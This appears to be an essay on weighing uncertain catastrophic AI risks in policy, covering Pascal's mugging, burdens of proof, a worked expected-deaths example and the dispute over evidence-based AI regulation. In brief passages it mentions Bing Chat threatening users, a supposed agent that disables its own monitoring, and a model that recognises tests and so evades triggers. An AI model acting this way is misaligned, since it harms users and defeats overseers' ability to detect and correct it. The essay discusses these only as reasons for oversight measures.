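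In the passage that *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* quotes, the wallet's contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. He puts the chance that the mugger will keep the promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected reward is:

*1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion = 100 happy days*

Pascal always chooses the option with the highest expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

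Pascal could assign smaller probabilities to bigger promises, but Yudkowsky noticed that a mugger can increase the promised reward faster than Pascal can lower its probability. In one mathematical notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and adding a single symbol to make 3^^^3 gives a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion levels high. The larger promise takes hardly any longer to state, so it is hard to justify cutting its probability by as much as the reward has grown. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses a scenario without magic. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal for a pint, and the argument relies on the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future.

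One response is to use a different decision rule, such as *stochastic dominance*, which the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018). This rule rules out an option if another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of success and a better chance of reaching some. Tarsney shows that when people are uncertain enough about how good the world will be regardless of their choice, the rule supports many of the same gambles as expected value. But it does not require them to accept a gamble that is attractive only because of a sufficiently tiny chance of an extreme reward.

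Pascal's mugging is a good reason not to let tiny probabilities dictate policy, but it applies to AI only if the probability of catastrophe is tiny. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which is about 38 trillion times Pascal's estimate for the mugger. That forecast may be badly wrong, but a critic who treats the risk as a mugging needs a reason to think it is wrong by that large a factor.

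### The worse the outcome, the lower the bar

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals already follow this principle when they investigate many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts make the opposite choice and let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. In both cases, the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse. Price thinks wrongly dismissing a risk of human extinction would be so much worse than wrongly investigating one that the burden falls on those who want to dismiss it.

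His main example is the *Challenger* space shuttle, which exploded after launch in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster per launch, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

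The engineers did not have many accidents to count, yet their judgement was far better than the official target. The shuttle case shows that an estimate can be useful without a long record. But the engineers had designed the seals and knew how they could fail, and nobody understands an AI system that well. Price acknowledges that the relevant expertise was much clearer in the *Challenger* case.

He suggests that the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, could serve as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the human species. But it is hard to decide what the AI equivalent of a flight is. If it is the release of a new model and companies release ten a year, the limit allows one catastrophe every million years. If it is a task and agents complete a billion a year, the limit allows 100 catastrophes a year.

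The strength of the case needed to act on a risk also depends on the proposed response. A small research programme costs little, so even a low probability of catastrophe can justify it, and Price's principle is more persuasive here. A worldwide pause in AI development needs a stronger case because it could lead to deaths by delaying new medicines. Thorstad's demand for a strong argument is therefore more reasonable for a pause than for research.

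### A worked example

Suppose that a measured harm kills 1,000 people a year. An unmeasured risk would kill a billion people if it happened, and experts agree only that its yearly probability is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The expected number of deaths per year is:

*low estimate: 1 billion ÷ 100,000 = 10,000*

*high estimate: 1 billion ÷ 100 = 10 million*

Even the low estimate is ten times the toll of the measured harm. The two would be equal only if the probability were 1 in a million. But an official who may use only precise estimates has to leave out the unmeasured risk, which in effect sets its probability to zero, a value none of the experts believes.

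The example shows that this rule is bad, but it relies on several unstated assumptions that matter for dividing a budget. One is the lower limit on the probability. If a sceptic could defend a probability of 1 in 10 million, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year and the measured harm would be worse.

The range also does not determine a best estimate. There are no data for choosing between the midpoint of 10,000 and 10 million, which is about 5 million, and the geometric mean, which is about 316,000. Someone who thinks in multiples might choose the geometric mean because it is about 32 times the low estimate and the high estimate is about 32 times larger again.

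Another assumption is that spending would reduce the risk. Suppose a government has enough money to halve the measured harm, saving 500 lives a year. The table shows how much of the unmeasured risk the same money would have to remove to do as much good.

| Yearly probability | Expected deaths per year | Share of the risk to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 5% |
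| 1 in 10 million | 100 | Impossible, since removing all of it would save only 100 |

Nobody could confirm that a programme had removed 5% of the risk, though that may sound easy. A badly designed programme could even increase the risk by making people overconfident.

The comparison also treats an expected death as equivalent to an actual one. At the low estimate, there is a 99% chance that the catastrophe will not happen in the next thousand years, while the measured harm would kill a million people in that time. It is not a mathematical mistake to feel a stronger duty to those million people, or to give the catastrophe extra weight because it would prevent future generations from being born, an effect the example ignores.

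### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

This disagreement affected a decision in 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic AI risks, and said that AI policy must rest on empirical evidence and science. The same month, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argued that any "highly committal" policy should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that major laws could do more harm than good if legislators did not understand the risks. They also wanted researchers to focus on *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

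Transformer, a publication on AI policy, took the sudden popularity of such appeals to imply that governments should not address catastrophic risks until they know more. That is only part of what Bommasani and colleagues wanted, since they also called for more research on extreme risks, more openness from developers and an early-warning system. But they did not explain how strong the evidence would have to be, or which policies were a big enough commitment to require it.

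Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the available evidence is itself biased. They give several reasons:

- **Companies choose what to disclose.** In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why.
- **Some effects are easier to study than others.** Developers can readily train a model not to make openly hostile remarks about a group, but subtler biases in its associations persist.
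- **A system can work well until it fails.** *Challenger* had completed nine successful missions before it exploded.

They also criticised five of the 2024 proposal's seventeen authors for not disclosing ties to industry. Such ties are a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but they do not refute it.

Casper and colleagues warn that industries have often demanded more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, for instance, a doctor urged the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Tobacco shows how companies can exploit uncertainty, but it is a case where the warnings were correct. To judge how often waiting is a mistake, one would also have to count the warnings that turned out to be false.

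Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do, from *process regulation*, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

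The list of 15 measures includes a register of powerful models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By February 2025, the European Union had adopted 14 of them at least in part, while the United States had adopted one, a government AI institute.

Companies have a reason not to document dangers unless the law requires it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could help the other side in a lawsuit. A duty to assess and report risks would give companies less reason to rely on ignorance as a defence. But such rules have drawbacks, and a company could produce reassuring paperwork without making its models safer.

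Process rules ease the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe, because they give governments an option besides restricting AI or waiting. The dilemma arises partly because the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures that generate evidence.

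The two sides of the dispute now largely agree on this approach. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, an interview about later work by Bommasani and others, urges policymakers to help scientists reach a consensus instead of just waiting for one. The two sides still disagree about restrictions. If the first conclusive evidence of a danger would be the catastrophe itself, better reporting may not provide proof in time, and governments will have to decide on restrictions without it.

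### Giving weight to risks without inventing figures

**Structured expert judgement** can inform such decisions without overstating the precision of experts' estimates. In the *Delphi method*, a panel answers a series of questionnaires, aiming for a consensus. But AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed about AI catastrophe after months of discussion. A consensus could conceal that disagreement, which is the most important information, so officials need to see the range of estimates and the reasons for it.

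A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to choose between policies. In the worked example, a policy that removed 10% of the unmeasured risk would save an expected 1,000 lives a year even at the lowest probability in the range, twice as many as halving the measured harm. Officials could prefer that policy without agreeing on a probability, though they would still have to judge whether a 10% reduction was realistic.

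Developers can also present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. This puts the burden of proof on developers, as Price wants. But someone has to decide what is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check developers' decisions about this before a model's release.

People who disagree about how likely a risk is can still cooperate by agreeing in advance on what would trigger a response. Several companies' safety frameworks already contain such triggers, known as *if-then commitments*. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a similar blueprint for matching possible developments in AI to suitable policy responses. Suppose a rule requires a company to withdraw any agent that disables its own monitoring. A sceptic who thinks this will never happen should expect the rule to impose almost no burden,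 while someone who expects it next year gets a safeguard.

A trigger depends on a reliable test, and a model that recognises when it is being tested may not set it off. The trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. Gradual disempowerment may never produce a single event that could serve as a trigger, so governments would also need to schedule regular reviews.

Incident reporting can replace some guesses with records. Casper and colleagues recommend it as one of 15 measures, and of the seven jurisdictions they examined, only the European Union had enacted it by February 2025. Reports are much more informative if companies also state how many runs they monitored and how thoroughly. Regulators should avoid punishing a company merely for reporting many incidents, because that would reward companies that don't look for them. Even an excellent reporting system can miss a danger that isn't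 preceded by minor incidents.

Reserved budgets protect work on hard-to-measure risks from competition with work whose results are easier to count. Casper and colleagues cite research suggesting that governments tend to underinvest in gathering evidence when they design institutions. A legislature could set aside a fixed share of its AI budget for risks that lack good data. Based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it could give the money to separate staff whose pay does not depend on measured results. NASA's search for asteroids shows that a government can fund work on a catastrophe with no modern example.

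The size of the share would be somewhat arbitrary, but legislators could openly defend it as a political choice. They should also consider what others already spend. Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy alone has directed $336 million to AI safety research, so public money might do more good elsewhere. To avoid funding endless speculation, legislators could make each grant temporary and renew it only if the work had produced a better test, ruled out a danger or changed a decision. The same budget could pay for research on AI's present effects on democracy, which also lack a good measure.
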